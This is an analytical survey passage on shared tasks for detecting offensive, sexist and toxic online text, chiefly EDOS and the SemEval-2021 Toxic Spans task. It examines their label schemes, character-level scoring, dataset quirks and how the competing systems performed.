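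The scoring measures differ too. TRAC used a weighted F1, which counts each class in proportion to its size, so performance on the common classes affects the score most. *Benchmarking Aggression Identification in Social Media* (Kumar, Ojha and colleagues, 2018) reports a best score of 0.64 on Facebook comments in both English and Hindi. On a surprise test set from a different social media platform, the best scores were 0.60 for English and 0.50 for Hindi.

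GermEval ranked teams by what it called macro-F1, but it calculated the figure from the averages of precision and recall over the classes:

macro-F1 (GermEval) = 2 × average precision × average recall / (average precision + average recall)

OffensEval's macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class. GermEval's official formula is different, and although the two often give close results, they can rank entries differently. In GermEval's 2018 main task, the runner-up scored 0.755 by the official formula, ahead of a run by the Hamburg team uhhLT at 0.752. Plain averages of their published class scores are 0.749 and 0.752, which would reverse the order.

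HASOC's results show that a score is hard to interpret without knowing its test set. Mandl and colleagues report a best macro-F1 of 0.51 for English, on 418 "hate and offensive" tweets and 395 others. Random guessing would score about 0.50. They conclude that the task is still challenging, but the "hate and offensive" class is mostly swearing, which simple systems usually find, so a problem with the test labels or the scoring seems at least as likely an explanation.

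### Tests of whether the labels match

*Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) compared the labels in six English datasets. Four came from competitions: TRAC, HatEval, the Kaggle toxicity challenge and a 2018 task on misogyny. The other two were collections of tweets from 2016 and 2017.

Their first experiment measured how similar the posts under different labels were. They represented each word by a vector, a list of numbers that places words with similar uses close together. They averaged the vectors for all posts under each label to get one point per label, then measured the distances between the points.

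Hate speech in the 2017 tweets was fairly close to Kaggle's "identity hate" and to HatEval's hate speech, but further from hate speech in the 2016 tweets. Kaggle's "toxic" and TRAC's "aggressive" did not appear close, although both are meant as general terms for hostile posts. Sexism in the 2016 tweets was closer to Kaggle's "toxic" than to the posts in the misogyny task.

These distances don't isolate the effect of definitions. Wikipedia editors argue about articles and TRAC's Facebook users argue about Indian politics, so their words would differ even if both datasets used the same guidelines. Fortuna and colleagues suggest that the Kaggle labels may cluster together partly because only those comments come from Wikipedia.

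In the second experiment, they ran Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, on all six datasets without retraining it. It did best on posts labelled toxic or offensive and worst on aggression, racism, severe toxicity and threats. Its scores also varied widely between datasets that used the same label. Perspective scored higher on toxicity in the 2017 tweets than on Kaggle's Wikipedia comments, even though its training data included comments from Wikipedia.

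Differences in the share of harmful posts could explain much of that last result. About 83% of the 2017 tweets are hateful or offensive, so a program that flagged every tweet would have a precision of 0.83, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.91 for the harmful class. Only about 10% of the Kaggle comments are harmful, so flagging every comment would give an F1 of just 0.18. Fortuna and colleagues acknowledge that class proportions greatly affect performance. Their experiment is good evidence that scores on these datasets aren't comparable, but weaker evidence about how much of the difference comes from the definitions.

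*THOS* (2023) provides a cleaner test because it labels each tweet in a new dataset separately for hate speech and offensive language. About 55% of the hate speech contained no offensive language, and much of the offensive language was not hate speech. The overlap would presumably be larger under OffensEval's definition, which also covers veiled insults. Even so, using either label in place of the other would produce many false positives and false negatives.

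At GermEval 2018, several teams added English datasets to their German training data, but Wiegand and colleagues found no consistent benefit. One team reported that its results got worse no matter how it added the English data. The organisers suggested that the English data may not have helped because datasets define abuse differently and few English ones contain as much abuse of migrants as the GermEval data. The difficulty of transfer between languages may also have contributed.

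### Should there be one definition?

There are good reasons for this variety. Criminal law in most countries does not prohibit ordinary swearing, while a children's website may want to remove all of it. Risch and colleagues widened their task because moderators also wanted help finding comments worth highlighting and claims worth checking. *Beyond Toxic* (2023) argues that toxicity datasets are not enough for advertisers, who want to keep their brands away from a wider range of unsuitable content. A single definition would serve most of these users badly. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, notes that earlier surveys often overlooked what the datasets were designed to do.

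Cultures and communities also disagree about what is harmful, and anyone writing a universal definition would have to choose between them. Wiegand and colleagues observe that whether a remark is an insult usually depends on the community and the situation.

When researchers invent a new labelling scheme for each dataset, it is hard to combine data or build on earlier results. Fortuna and colleagues recommend defining categories clearly and distinctly, avoiding new names for existing concepts, and showing how any new category relates to the old ones. They also found an inconsistency in Kaggle's labels. "Obscene" seems to be meant as a kind of "toxic", but 317 comments are labelled obscene and not toxic.

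I think the stronger complaint is about broad labels whose parts nobody can separate afterwards.

HASOC's finer labels are public, so researchers can exclude profanity from its "hate and offensive" category. GermEval 2021's annotators recorded sarcasm, shouting and insults separately, but the organisers released only the combined label, so researchers who don't consider sarcasm toxic cannot exclude it.

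### From misogynous memes to eleven kinds of sexism

Two SemEval tasks narrowed the subject to abuse of women. MAMI, in 2022, used memes, whose meaning often depends on the picture and caption together. *SemiMemes* (2023) reports that the MAMI dataset has 10,000 memes for training and 1,000 for testing. Systems first decided whether a meme was misogynous and then assigned one or more of four types: shaming, stereotype, objectification and violence.

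Narrowing the subject to misogyny in memes did not make the labels easy to apply. *Multimodal and Explainable Internet Meme Classification* (2022) reports agreement between annotators, measured by Fleiss's kappa, of 0.58 on whether a meme is misogynous and 0.34 on the type of misogyny. Yu, Boenninghoff and colleagues (2022), in *RubCSG at SemEval-2022 Task 5*, came eleventh on the first of these decisions with a macro-F1 of 0.755.

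EDOS, the Explainable Detection of Online Sexism task, has the most detailed labels for whole posts. *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Kirk, Yin and colleagues, 2023) defines sexism as any abuse of women based on their gender, alone or combined with another identity such as race or religion. It uses "sexism" rather than "misogyny" to include subtle prejudice as well as open hatred.

Half of the 20,000 comments came from Reddit, mainly from forums associated with anti-feminism, and half from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. To avoid collecting only comments with obvious slurs, the organisers combined six sampling methods, including selection by keyword, by toxicity score and by strong disagreement between two classifiers. About 24% of the comments were sexist.

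Nineteen trained annotators, all women, labelled the comments, with three annotators per comment, and experts settled disagreements. The organisers had first tried crowd workers on 200 comments with known answers. The crowd's majority vote labelled nearly everything sexist, so it was right on 96% of the sexist comments but only 4% of the others. It picked the correct type of sexism, out of eleven, for 14% of the sexist comments, compared with 72% for the trained annotators. This comparison probably overstates the trained annotators' advantage, because they had to pass a 200-comment screening test that appears to have used the same comments.

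Below the first level, the scheme has four categories and eleven finer types, which the organisers call vectors:

| Category | Finer types | Test comments | Missed by all ten best systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | Threats of harm; incitement | 89 | 10% |
| Derogation | Descriptive attacks; emotive attacks; dehumanising or sexually objectifying attacks | 454 | 7% |
| Animosity | Casual gendered slurs; claims of fixed gender differences; backhanded compliments; condescending advice | 333 | 12% |
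| Prejudiced discussion | Support for mistreating individual women; support for discrimination against women as a group | 94 | 17% |

The last column divides the number of missed comments by the size of each category. Kirk and colleagues report only each category's share of the misses, which was 41% for animosity and 9% for threats. They expected this because animosity is often implicit and threats are usually explicit. But threats also make up 9% of the sexist test comments, so the systems missed them at about the same rate as sexist comments in general. The systems did worst on prejudiced discussion, which includes excuses for violence and arguments for keeping women out of power.

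### Results at the three levels

| Macro-F1 | Sexist or not | Four categories | Eleven types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 0.875 | 0.733 | 0.561 |
| Median entry | 0.832 | 0.619 | 0.423 |
| Organisers' best baseline | 0.824 | 0.593 | 0.317 |
| Always the most common label | 0.431 | 0.159 | 0.032 |

As in OffensEval, the finer tasks included only posts that really belonged there.

Rare types account for part of the fall in scores. The training data has 717 descriptive attacks but only 47 examples of condescending advice, and each type contributes one eleventh of the final score. The four rarest types make up 7% of the sexist test comments. A system that recognised none of them but classified everything else correctly would score at most 7/11, or 0.64. *Explaining Matters* (2025), a later study using EDOS, targets the five rarest classes with one of its methods for creating extra training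 examples.

Systems often mixed up descriptive attacks with claims of fixed gender differences because both use stereotypes, although only the attacks are openly negative. They also confused emotive attacks with casual slurs, since the same word can belong to either type depending on whether the writer means to attack women.

The organisers also gave teams two million unlabelled comments, a million from each platform. A team could continue a language model's training on these before fine-tuning it, much as UHH-LT had done with tweets in OffensEval. The organisers tried this with DeBERTa, a successor to BERT. Its score stayed at 0.824 on the first level, but rose from 0.479 to 0.593 on the four categories and from 0.152 to 0.317 on the eleven types. DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, improved by only two points on the eleven types and got slightly worse on the four categories. Unlabelled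 text can evidently help, but DeBERTa's large gains may partly reflect its low initial scores.

### Does a finer category explain a decision?

Kirk and colleagues argue that a bare label such as "sexist" confuses users and makes moderation mistakes harder to challenge. The full scheme labels the comment about delicate flowers as sexist, then as animosity, then as a backhanded compliment. A moderator can compare that description with the comment, and the commenter can dispute something specific. Finer labels also let a platform treat a threat differently from a patronising joke.

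But the description is useful only when it is right, and the best system scored just 0.56, so many descriptions could be wrong. A user given the wrong reason may trust the decision less than a user given no reason. The competition scored the accuracy of the labels but did not test whether they helped moderators or users.

A category also doesn't show why a system chose it. A classifier might label the flower comment a backhanded compliment because it has learned what condescension looks like, or because "delicate" often appeared with that label in training. The output would be the same either way. In a long comment, the category doesn't show which sentence it applies to. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is one of several, and mention another in which systems mark the words that justify a label.

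## Why did the task move from labelling posts to marking toxic words, and how was that scored?

Toxic Spans Detection, the SemEval task on marking toxic words, ran in January 2021. Its organisers wanted to help moderators. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2021) argue in *SemEval-2021 Task 5* that highlighting the offending words would let a moderator find the problem in a flagged post faster, especially a long one, and accept or overrule a classifier's verdict more easily. SemEval's *Task description* adds that moderators on news sites often deal with long comments and prefer highlighting to an unexplained score for each post.

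Suppose a 300-word comment about a council budget ends by calling the mayor a crook. A classifier for whole posts labels it "toxic", and the moderator has to read to the end to find out why. If a system marks the toxic words instead and highlights "crook", the moderator can see the reason immediately. If it highlights "budget", the moderator can see that the flag is probably a mistake.

*UIT-E10dot3 at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Hoang, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2021) suggests that a site could hide only the toxic words and leave the rest of the comment, which would restrict free speech less than removing the whole comment.

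The competition compared the systems' marks with those of paid annotators, but did not measure whether highlighting saved moderators time. The posts averaged about 200 characters, or perhaps 35 words, so most were not the lengthy comments the organisers had described.

### Where the comments came from

The start-up Civil Comments launched in 2015, when many publishers were closing their comment sections because moderation took too much work. Its software had commenters review and flag one another's comments. The company closed in 2017 for financial reasons, and its founders worked with Jigsaw to publish about two million of the comments. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) describes them as coming from independent English-language news sites.

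Crowd workers then rated the comments as "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic", using the same definition of toxicity as Jigsaw's Perspective classifier. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) report 1.8 million rated comments, of which 8% were toxic, which would be about 144,000. Pavlopoulos and colleagues started from only about 30,000 comments that a majority of at least three raters had called toxic, and they do not explain the difference.

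From this pool they built the new dataset in five steps.

1. They sent a sample of the comments to workers on the crowdsourcing platform Appen, choosing only workers who had agreed to see adult content. They aimed for seven workers per comment, but some comments ended up with fewer.
2. They told the workers that most earlier raters had found the comment toxic, and asked them to highlight the word sequences responsible. A worker could highlight several stretches of any length.
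3. The workers put each stretch into one of five categories: insult, threat, identity-based attack, profanity or obscenity, and other toxicity.
4. A worker who thought that the comment was not toxic, or that all of it was, had to tick a box and highlight nothing.
5. The organisers merged the five categories into one, removed duplicates and the posts they had used to test the workers, and divided the remaining 10,629 posts into three sets.

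The categories were mainly meant to get the workers thinking about what they were highlighting. Insults were by far the most common, appearing in more than 6,000 of the 7,939 training posts. Because the categories were merged, systems had to find toxic words but not distinguish a threat from a swear word.

The table combines the organisers' figures with counts of posts with no toxic span. *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) gives these counts for the trial and training sets, and Hoang and colleagues give the percentage for the test set.

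| | Trial | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 690 | 7,939 | 2,000 |
| Raters per post | 2 to 7 | 2 to 7 | 3 to 7 |
| Average length of a post, in characters | 199 | 205 | 186 |
| Average number of toxic spans per post | 1.43 | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| Average length of a toxic span, in characters | 10.8 | 13.1 | 7.9 |
| Posts with no toxic span | 43 (6.2%) | 485 (6.1%) | 394 (19.7%) |

### A vote on every character

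Two people who agree that a post is toxic may still highlight different parts of it. The organisers found moderate agreement between the workers. In the gold labels, they marked a character as toxic, even if it was a space, when a majority of the workers who rated the post had highlighted it. An unbroken run of toxic characters is a toxic span.

The vote tends to shorten phrases. If four of seven raters highlight "idiot" and the other three highlight "complete idiot", the gold span is "idiot", because only three raters highlighted "complete".

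It can also leave nothing. Suppose seven raters find this invented comment toxic but highlight different words: "Another brilliant plan from the clowns at city hall. Did a toddler write it?"

| Raters | What they highlight |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | "clowns" |
| 3 | "the clowns at city hall" |
| 4 and 5 | "Did a toddler write it?" |
| 6 | "toddler" |
| 7 | "brilliant", as sarcasm |

All seven raters highlighted something in the post. "Clowns" and "toddler" get three votes each and "brilliant" gets one. A majority of seven is four, so no character is toxic in the gold labels.

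The tick-boxes can also produce empty gold labels. Raters are supposed to tick a box if they think every word of a comment is toxic. If four of seven do so, only three are left to highlight anything, and the gold labels are as empty as if the four had found the comment harmless. Some raters didn't follow the instruction, since Hoang and colleagues found 212 training posts and 16 test posts whose gold spans cover nearly all of the text.

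Some posts with no gold span contain obvious insults. One test post reads "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove." *UIT-ISE-NLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Luu and Nguyen, 2021) gives another, which calls President Trump "a loser". In other posts, the hostility comes from the message as a whole and is hard to attribute to particular words.

In a later paper by the organisers, *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis* (Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues, 2022), five workers reread 87 posts that earlier raters had called toxic, and a majority found only 51 of them toxic. Another likely reason some posts have no span is therefore that the new raters disagreed with the original verdict. The share of posts without a span also depends heavily on how the annotation is done. In the version of the dataset described in that paper, which had three raters per post,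 nearly half of about 11,000 posts had no gold span.

### Scoring the overlap

The scorer numbers the characters of each post from zero and compares two sets of positions: *G*, the positions that are toxic in the gold labels, and *A*, the positions in the system's answer. Precision, recall and F1 then work as they do for whole posts, but count characters. With |*A*| for the number of positions in *A*, and *A* ∩ *G* for the positions that are in both sets, the formulas are:

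precision = |A ∩ G| / |A|

recall = |A ∩ G| / |G|

character F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2|A ∩ G| / (|A| + |G|)

In the test post "Youre an idiot." (without an apostrophe), the gold span is "idiot", characters 9 to 13. A system might instead mark "an idiot", characters 6 to 13.

1. The system has marked eight characters, and five of them are in the gold span. Precision is 5/8, or 0.625.
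2. It has found all five gold characters, so recall is 1.
3. Character F1 is 2 × 0.625 × 1 / 1.625, or 0.77.

Other answers to the same post would score as follows:

| Answer | Characters marked | Precision | Recall | Character F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "idiot" | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "an idiot" | 8 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.77 |
| The whole post | 15 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| "Youre" | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Marking "an" as well lowers the score by 23 points, although a moderator would hardly notice the difference. The penalty is large because the gold span is short. Adding the same three characters to a correct 40-character span would lower the score by less than four points.

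Another test post has two toxic spans: "Nah, the only asshole is the asshole firing a rifle within city limits." The gold labels include both uses of the insult, 14 characters in all. A system that marks only one has perfect precision but a recall of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. A system that marks everything from the first insult to the end of the second covers 22 characters and scores 0.78, despite including "is the".

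A system's final score is its average character F1 over all 2,000 test posts, so a three-word post counts as much as a long one. This score is not comparable with OffensEval's macro-F1.

### A measure from research on propaganda

The organisers credit the idea of scoring by character to research on news articles. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019), by Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, trained annotators marked passages that used any of 18 propaganda techniques, such as name-calling and appeals to fear. Standard tests for finding names in text give credit only if a system marks both ends of a name exactly. That would have been too strict for propaganda, where a passage can be one word or several sentences, so Da San Martino and colleagues gave partial credit for the characters a system got right. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020) describes a SemEval competition on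 propaganda that also gave credit for partial matches.

The toxic spans measure is simpler than the propaganda measure, which computes the overlap for each passage, requires the system to name the right technique, and then averages over passages. The toxic spans task has only one class and puts all the toxic characters of a post into one set, so long spans count for more than short ones in the same post. Suppose a post has gold spans of 5 and 20 characters, and a system finds only the longer one. Its recall is 1/2 and its F1 is 0.67 when counted by passage, but 20/25 and 0.89 when counted by character.

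### Posts with no gold span

If a post has no gold span, recall would mean dividing by zero. The organisers therefore added a rule for these posts:

- A system that marks nothing scores 1.
- A system that marks anything, even a single character, scores 0.

No partial credit is possible here, and one rater's decision can reverse the result. In the invented comment about city hall, a system that marks "clowns" scores 0, but it would have scored 1 if the seventh rater had highlighted "clowns" as well as "brilliant", because the word would then have had four votes. The rule also produces an odd result when most raters considered a whole comment toxic. If they ticked the box as instructed, a system that marks every word scores 0.

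These posts make up 394 of the 2,000 in the test set. A system that always returns an empty answer gets 1 on each of them and 0 on the rest, so its final score is 19.7%, higher than the 12.2% of the organisers' random baseline. That baseline marks each character with a probability of one half, so it almost never leaves a post blank and gets almost nothing from the 394. A system that marks something in every post can score at most 80.3%, even if it finds every gold span exactly.

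The final score can be split into two parts:

score = 0.197 × (share of empty posts left blank) + 0.803 × (average F1 on the other posts)

A system that averages 0.80 on the posts with spans and leaves 20% of the empty posts blank would score 0.039 + 0.642, or 68.2%. If it left 60% of the empty posts blank, with no other change, its score would rise to 76.1%. On the training set, where only 6.1% of the posts are empty, the same improvement would add just 2.4 points. A team that tuned its system on the training data would therefore have had much less reason to work on leaving empty posts blank.

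### Differences between the training and test posts

The test posts have fewer and shorter spans than the training posts, with an average of 0.92 spans per post compared with 1.39. Posts without any spans explain only part of this difference, because posts with at least one span average about 1.15 in the test set and 1.48 in the training set. A system that learned how much to mark from the training posts would therefore tend to mark too much in the test posts.

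This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the organisers had divided the posts at random, the share of empty posts in a test set of 2,000 would rarely have differed from the overall share by more than a percentage point or two. They must have selected or labelled the test posts differently. They report that every test post had at least three raters, while some training posts had only two. But if a majority means more than half, a character in a post with two raters would have counted as toxic only if both highlighted it, which should have left more of the training posts empty.

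The organisers accepted ten submissions a day from each team in the first week of the evaluation, five a day in the second and one a day in the third. A team could therefore submit more than a hundred times, although SemEval had recommended a limit of ten in 2019. The organisers reduced the daily limit to make it harder for teams to fit their systems to the test set through repeated submissions, but they also wanted a long evaluation period with many submissions to attract interest.

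### Mostly single words, and only toxic posts

Most gold spans in the training set are single words. "Stupid" and "idiot" each appear hundreds of times and are also frequent in the test set, so a system can get many posts right by learning a list of insults. Longer expressions such as "white trash" are rarer and vary more between the two sets. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) reports an average span length of 2.29 words across the trial and training posts, but a few very long spans, including one of 176 words, raise that average.

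The data are therefore a better test of finding openly abusive words than of finding toxic phrases whose meaning depends on context. Scoring by character also matters less than one would expect from the formula, because a system that marks one word when the gold span is one word usually scores either 1 or 0.

A more serious limit is that every post in the competition came from the pool that earlier raters had called toxic, so systems were never tested on ordinary harmless comments. In *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*, Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023) tested systems on such comments by adding harmless posts from Civil Comments until these made up half of the data. They used the same scoring rule, which gave a system 1 for leaving a harmless post blank and 0 for marking anything in it.

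A BERT model trained to mark toxic spans left only 51% of the harmless posts unmarked. When a second BERT model first decided whether each post was toxic, the combined system left 95% of them unmarked. The score on toxic posts fell only slightly, from 64.4% to 63.9%.

On a real site where 8% of comments are toxic, as in Civil Comments, 920 of every 1,000 comments would be harmless. At the rates Schouten and colleagues measured, the first system would highlight words in about 450 of these and the combined system in about 50. The competition's score could not reflect this difference, although a moderator would quickly notice it. Pavlopoulos and colleagues recommended that future competitions require systems to decide whether a post is toxic before marking words in it.

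## What did the systems in the 2021 toxic spans competition learn to do?

The systems mostly learned which words are insults. Ninety-one teams submitted valid answers, and most fine-tuned BERT or a related model on the organisers' training posts. The best system achieved a character F1 of 70.83%, about six points higher than a list of 119 words taken from the same posts. The systems found single-word insults quite reliably but usually missed part of a longer phrase. They nearly always marked something, even when the gold labels were empty.

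### Three ways to find the words

Take the invented comment "That lying crook is an idiot." and suppose that its gold spans are "lying crook" and "idiot".

Most teams used sequence labelling, which tags each word as B (the beginning of a span), I (a later word inside it) or O (outside any span). Some teams instead used span extraction, which predicts where each span starts and ends.

| | That | lying | crook | is | an | idiot |
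|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | O | B | I | O | O | B |
| Start of a span? | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| End of a span? | no | no | yes | no | no | yes |

A tagger built on BERT scores the three tags for each word. If it picks the best tag for each word separately, it can produce an impossible sequence, such as an I directly after an O. Many teams therefore added a conditional random field (CRF), a layer that scores whole sequences:

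score of a sequence = sum of the scores of its tags + sum of the scores of its neighbouring pairs

The system learns the pair scores in training. Suppose BERT gives "lying" 2.1 for O and 2.0 for B, and gives "crook" 1.5 for I and 1.2 for B. The best separate choices are O and I, which cannot occur together. If the CRF has learned a score of −4 for O followed by I, +1 for B followed by I and 0 for the other pairs, the totals are:

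- O, I: 2.1 + 1.5 − 4 = −0.4
- O, B: 2.1 + 1.2 + 0 = 3.3
- B, B: 2.0 + 1.2 + 0 = 3.2
- B, I: 2.0 + 1.5 + 1 = 4.5

The system chooses the labels B, I and marks "lying crook". The CRF layer made little difference. *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* reports 65.4% for BERT alone and 65.2% with a CRF. Most gold spans are single words, so the CRF had few label sequences to correct.

Span extraction comes from research on reading comprehension, where a system answers a question by copying a passage from a text. *HITSZ-HLT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which BERT estimates the probabilities that each word starts or ends a span. The system keeps every start and end with a probability above 0.5, then joins each start to the nearest end to its right. If it misses "crook" as an end in the example, it joins "lying" to "idiot" and marks "lying crook is an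 idiot". That answer still has an F1 of 0.82, although it highlights most of the comment.

The remaining approach, rationale extraction, uses labels for whole posts. A team trains a classifier to separate toxic posts from harmless ones, then works out which words its verdict depends on and marks those. Teams did this in several ways:

- Erasing: remove one word at a time and measure how far the toxicity score falls.
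- LIME: remove many random sets of words, record the classifier's score each time, and fit a simple formula that gives each word a weight.
- SHAP: estimate a word's average effect over different combinations of the other words, a method borrowed from game theory.
- Attention: read off the weights that a neural network gives to the words when it combines them into a summary of the post.

Erasing one word at a time can miss an insult when the comment contains another. Suppose a classifier gives the example a toxicity score of 0.95. The score falls to 0.90 without "crook", 0.80 without "idiot" and 0.10 without either. Erasing "crook" lowers the score by only 0.05 because "idiot" remains. SHAP also counts how much "crook" adds to the score when "idiot" is absent, which is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. If the other words stay fixed, the SHAP value of "crook" is the average of 0.05 and 0.70, or 0.375. The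 value of "idiot" is the average of 0.15 and 0.80, or 0.475, so SHAP identifies both insults.

All four methods give each word a score, and a team has to choose the cut-off for marking a word. Pluciński and Klimczak (2021), in *GHOST at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, chose their cut-offs by trying different values on posts with gold spans. Their classifiers had learned only from labels on whole posts, but the finished systems still depended on some span labels.

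### The winner and the runner-up

HITSZ-HLT, a team from the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen and a securities firm, combined three systems built on the standard smaller version of BERT. Two were taggers with a CRF, one of which also had an LSTM layer between BERT and the CRF. The third predicted where toxic spans start and end. Separately they scored 69.44%, 69.34% and 69.34%. The team then marked every character that at least two systems had marked, which raised the score to 70.83%. The systems evidently made different mistakes, and this vote removed some of them.

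Zhu and colleagues compared the two approaches on different kinds of posts:

| Gold spans in the post | Tagging | Starts and ends |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 68.49% | 69.11% |
| Several | 77.10% | 73.74% |

Tagging did better on posts with several spans, where span extraction can pair the wrong start and end words. Pavlopoulos and colleagues, the organisers, conclude that span extraction is slightly better on posts with a single span. That conclusion is shaky because their single-span group also includes the 394 posts with no gold span. The group has about 1,800 posts, so span extraction's whole lead of 0.62 points would be explained if it correctly left 11 more of those 394 posts unmarked than tagging did.

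Other teams found tagging better overall. In *NLRG at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, Chhablani, Sharma and colleagues (2021) tried both approaches with the larger versions of BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, a variant of BERT trained to predict whole stretches of hidden text. The taggers scored between 67.8% and 68.6%, and the span extractors between 65.6% and 66.7%. Their span extractors learned from one span at a time, so a post with two insults became two training examples, and in each the other insult counted as a wrong answer. Hoang and colleagues instead cut the other spans out of the text, which left broken sentences in the training data. Their span extractor scored 52.1%, compared with 67.0% for an off-the-shelf tagger designed to find names.

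The runner-up, S-NLP, scored 70.77%. In *S-NLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) built two systems from a version of RoBERTa that other developers had trained to classify whole comments from Civil Comments as toxic or harmless. With a simple tagger on top, this version scored 69.30%, compared with 68.62% for ordinary RoBERTa.

In one of them, the tagger acted as a "teacher" and labelled the words of 30,000 other toxic comments. A "student" model then learned from its high-confidence labels and the organisers' training posts. The extra comments helped very little, with the student scoring 69.54% and the teacher 69.44% after some tidying of its output. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the student also learned the teacher's errors. The other system combined RoBERTa's representation of each word with representations from other language tools and scored 70.26%.

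S-NLP's final answer kept only the characters that both systems had marked. Keeping every character that either had marked would have lowered the score to 69.12%. Chhablani and colleagues found the same pattern when they combined three saved versions of one tagger. Keeping only the characters all three marked scored 69.0%, while keeping the characters any of them marked scored 67.7%. Individual systems marked too much, as one would expect, since they were trained on posts with more and longer spans than the test posts.

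### How much better than a word list?

The main results cover a wide range, but the better entries are close together:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| HITSZ-HLT, first place | 70.83% |
| S-NLP, second place | 70.77% |
| Median team | 67.58% |
| Best word list built from the training data | 64.98% |
| BERT with SHAP | 59.87% |
| LSTM with attention | 50.07% |
| LSTM with erased words | 38.29% |
| Random marking | 12.22% |

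Zhu and colleagues built the word list themselves as an alternative to their main system. For each word in the training posts, they calculated:

toxicity of a word = times it occurs inside a toxic span / times it occurs at all

They kept words with a toxicity above 0.5, meaning that more than half of a word's uses were inside toxic spans. This left 119 words, which the system marked wherever they occurred. Of the cut-offs they tried, 0.5 gave the best result, but they appear to have compared them on the test posts, which would make the list's score slightly too high.

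A word list's score depends heavily on how its words are chosen. In their 2022 follow-up, on a slightly different version of the dataset, Pavlopoulos and colleagues marked every word that had occurred inside a training span, and scored 41.0%. Toxic phrases contain words such as "of" and "the", so a list with no cut-off marks these harmless words wherever they occur. Ready-made lists did badly because they don't match what these annotators highlighted. Two lists of abusive words that Michael Wiegand and colleagues had published in 2018, the longer with 2,989 words, scored 33.1% and 51.0%. When Zhu and colleagues added synonyms to their own list, it found more of the toxic characters but also marked more harmless ones, and its score fell to 64.1%.

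The list of 119 words reached 92% of the winning system's score without using any context. Zhu and colleagues report that the list had slightly higher precision than the winner (76.7% compared with 75.0%) but much lower recall (82.2% compared with 89.7%). On these figures, the winner led because it found toxic words that the list lacks.

The precision figures need caution, however, because they are averages over posts and Zhu and colleagues do not explain how they scored posts in which a list marked nothing. They report a precision of 75.1% for Wiegand's shorter list, but Schouten and colleagues report 44.7% for what appears to be the same list, tested on the same posts. The most likely reason for the gap is that Zhu and colleagues gave posts with nothing marked a perfect precision score, which favours short lists because they more often match nothing.

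When Schouten and colleagues built their own list by the same method, it scored 59.8%, compared with 64.4% for a BERT tagger. BERT had both higher precision (64.7% against 59.5%) and higher recall (87.4% against 84.5%). The earlier list's higher precision may therefore be an artefact, but this result confirms that a word list can score close to a neural network.

Schouten and colleagues' harmless comments are a better test of whether BERT had learned to use context. The list left 59% of them unmarked, while BERT left only 51%. A tagger that could recognise harmless uses of a word should have done better than a list that cannot. But every training post came from a pool of toxic comments, so the taggers had seen few harmless uses. The winner's six-point lead is therefore good evidence that it had a wider vocabulary and some skill with phrases, but weak evidence that it could judge whether a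 word was toxic in a particular comment.

Both methods also depended heavily on the kind of posts they learned from. When Schouten and colleagues trained them on posts from Twitter and Gab and tested them on the competition's comments, BERT scored 25.7% and the new list 13.6%. Wiegand's longer list, which needs no training, scored 46.1%.

### Posts with no gold span

Several teams reported very poor results on the 394 test posts with no gold span. Ding and Jurgens (2021), in *HamiltonDinggg at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, found that their fine-tuned RoBERTa averaged 0.058 on them. A system scores either 1 or 0 on each such post, so theirs must have left about 23 of them blank. Nguyen and colleagues report that S-NLP's system wrongly marked words in 469 posts, including 308 of the 394 with no gold span, so it must have left the other 86 blank.

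These counts make it possible to work out how well each system did on the 1,606 posts that do have spans:

| | RoBERTa, Ding and Jurgens | S-NLP |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 67.5% | 70.8% |
| Empty posts left blank | 23 of 394 | 86 of 394 |
| Average F1 on posts with spans | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The first system scored almost exactly the median and S-NLP came second out of 91, but they were about equally good at marking toxic words in posts that had any. S-NLP scored 3.3 points higher, and 3.15 of those points came from leaving 63 more answers blank on posts with no toxic words to mark, each worth 0.05 points.

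Nguyen and colleagues' system failed on 308 posts that had no toxic words marked in the reference labels, but they thought many of these posts did contain insults. One calls a group of legislators "ignorant, clueless" and "moronic". A system that overlooked those words and marked nothing would have scored 1, the maximum, on that post.

*UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* describes an experiment that shows how much the score depends on deciding whether to mark anything in a post. The team trained a classifier with an attention layer on whole comments, and marked words only if it classified the comment as hateful. This scored 60.9%, higher than any rationale method in the organisers' comparison. When the team replaced the classifier's prediction with the correct label for each post, the score rose to 80.8%. All the posts came from a pool of toxic comments, so the "correct label" presumably means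 whether the post has a gold span. On that reading, knowing when to mark nothing raised the score by about 20 points, far more than the gap between the winner and the word list.

### Phrases and function words

S-NLP's system missed 218 of the single-word gold spans in the test set, or roughly 13%, but it missed at least one word in 158 of the 200 spans with two or more words, or 79%. Of the 42 longer spans it marked completely, 38 had only two words. The attention system in *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* similarly found 78% of single-word spans but only 16% of longer ones in full.

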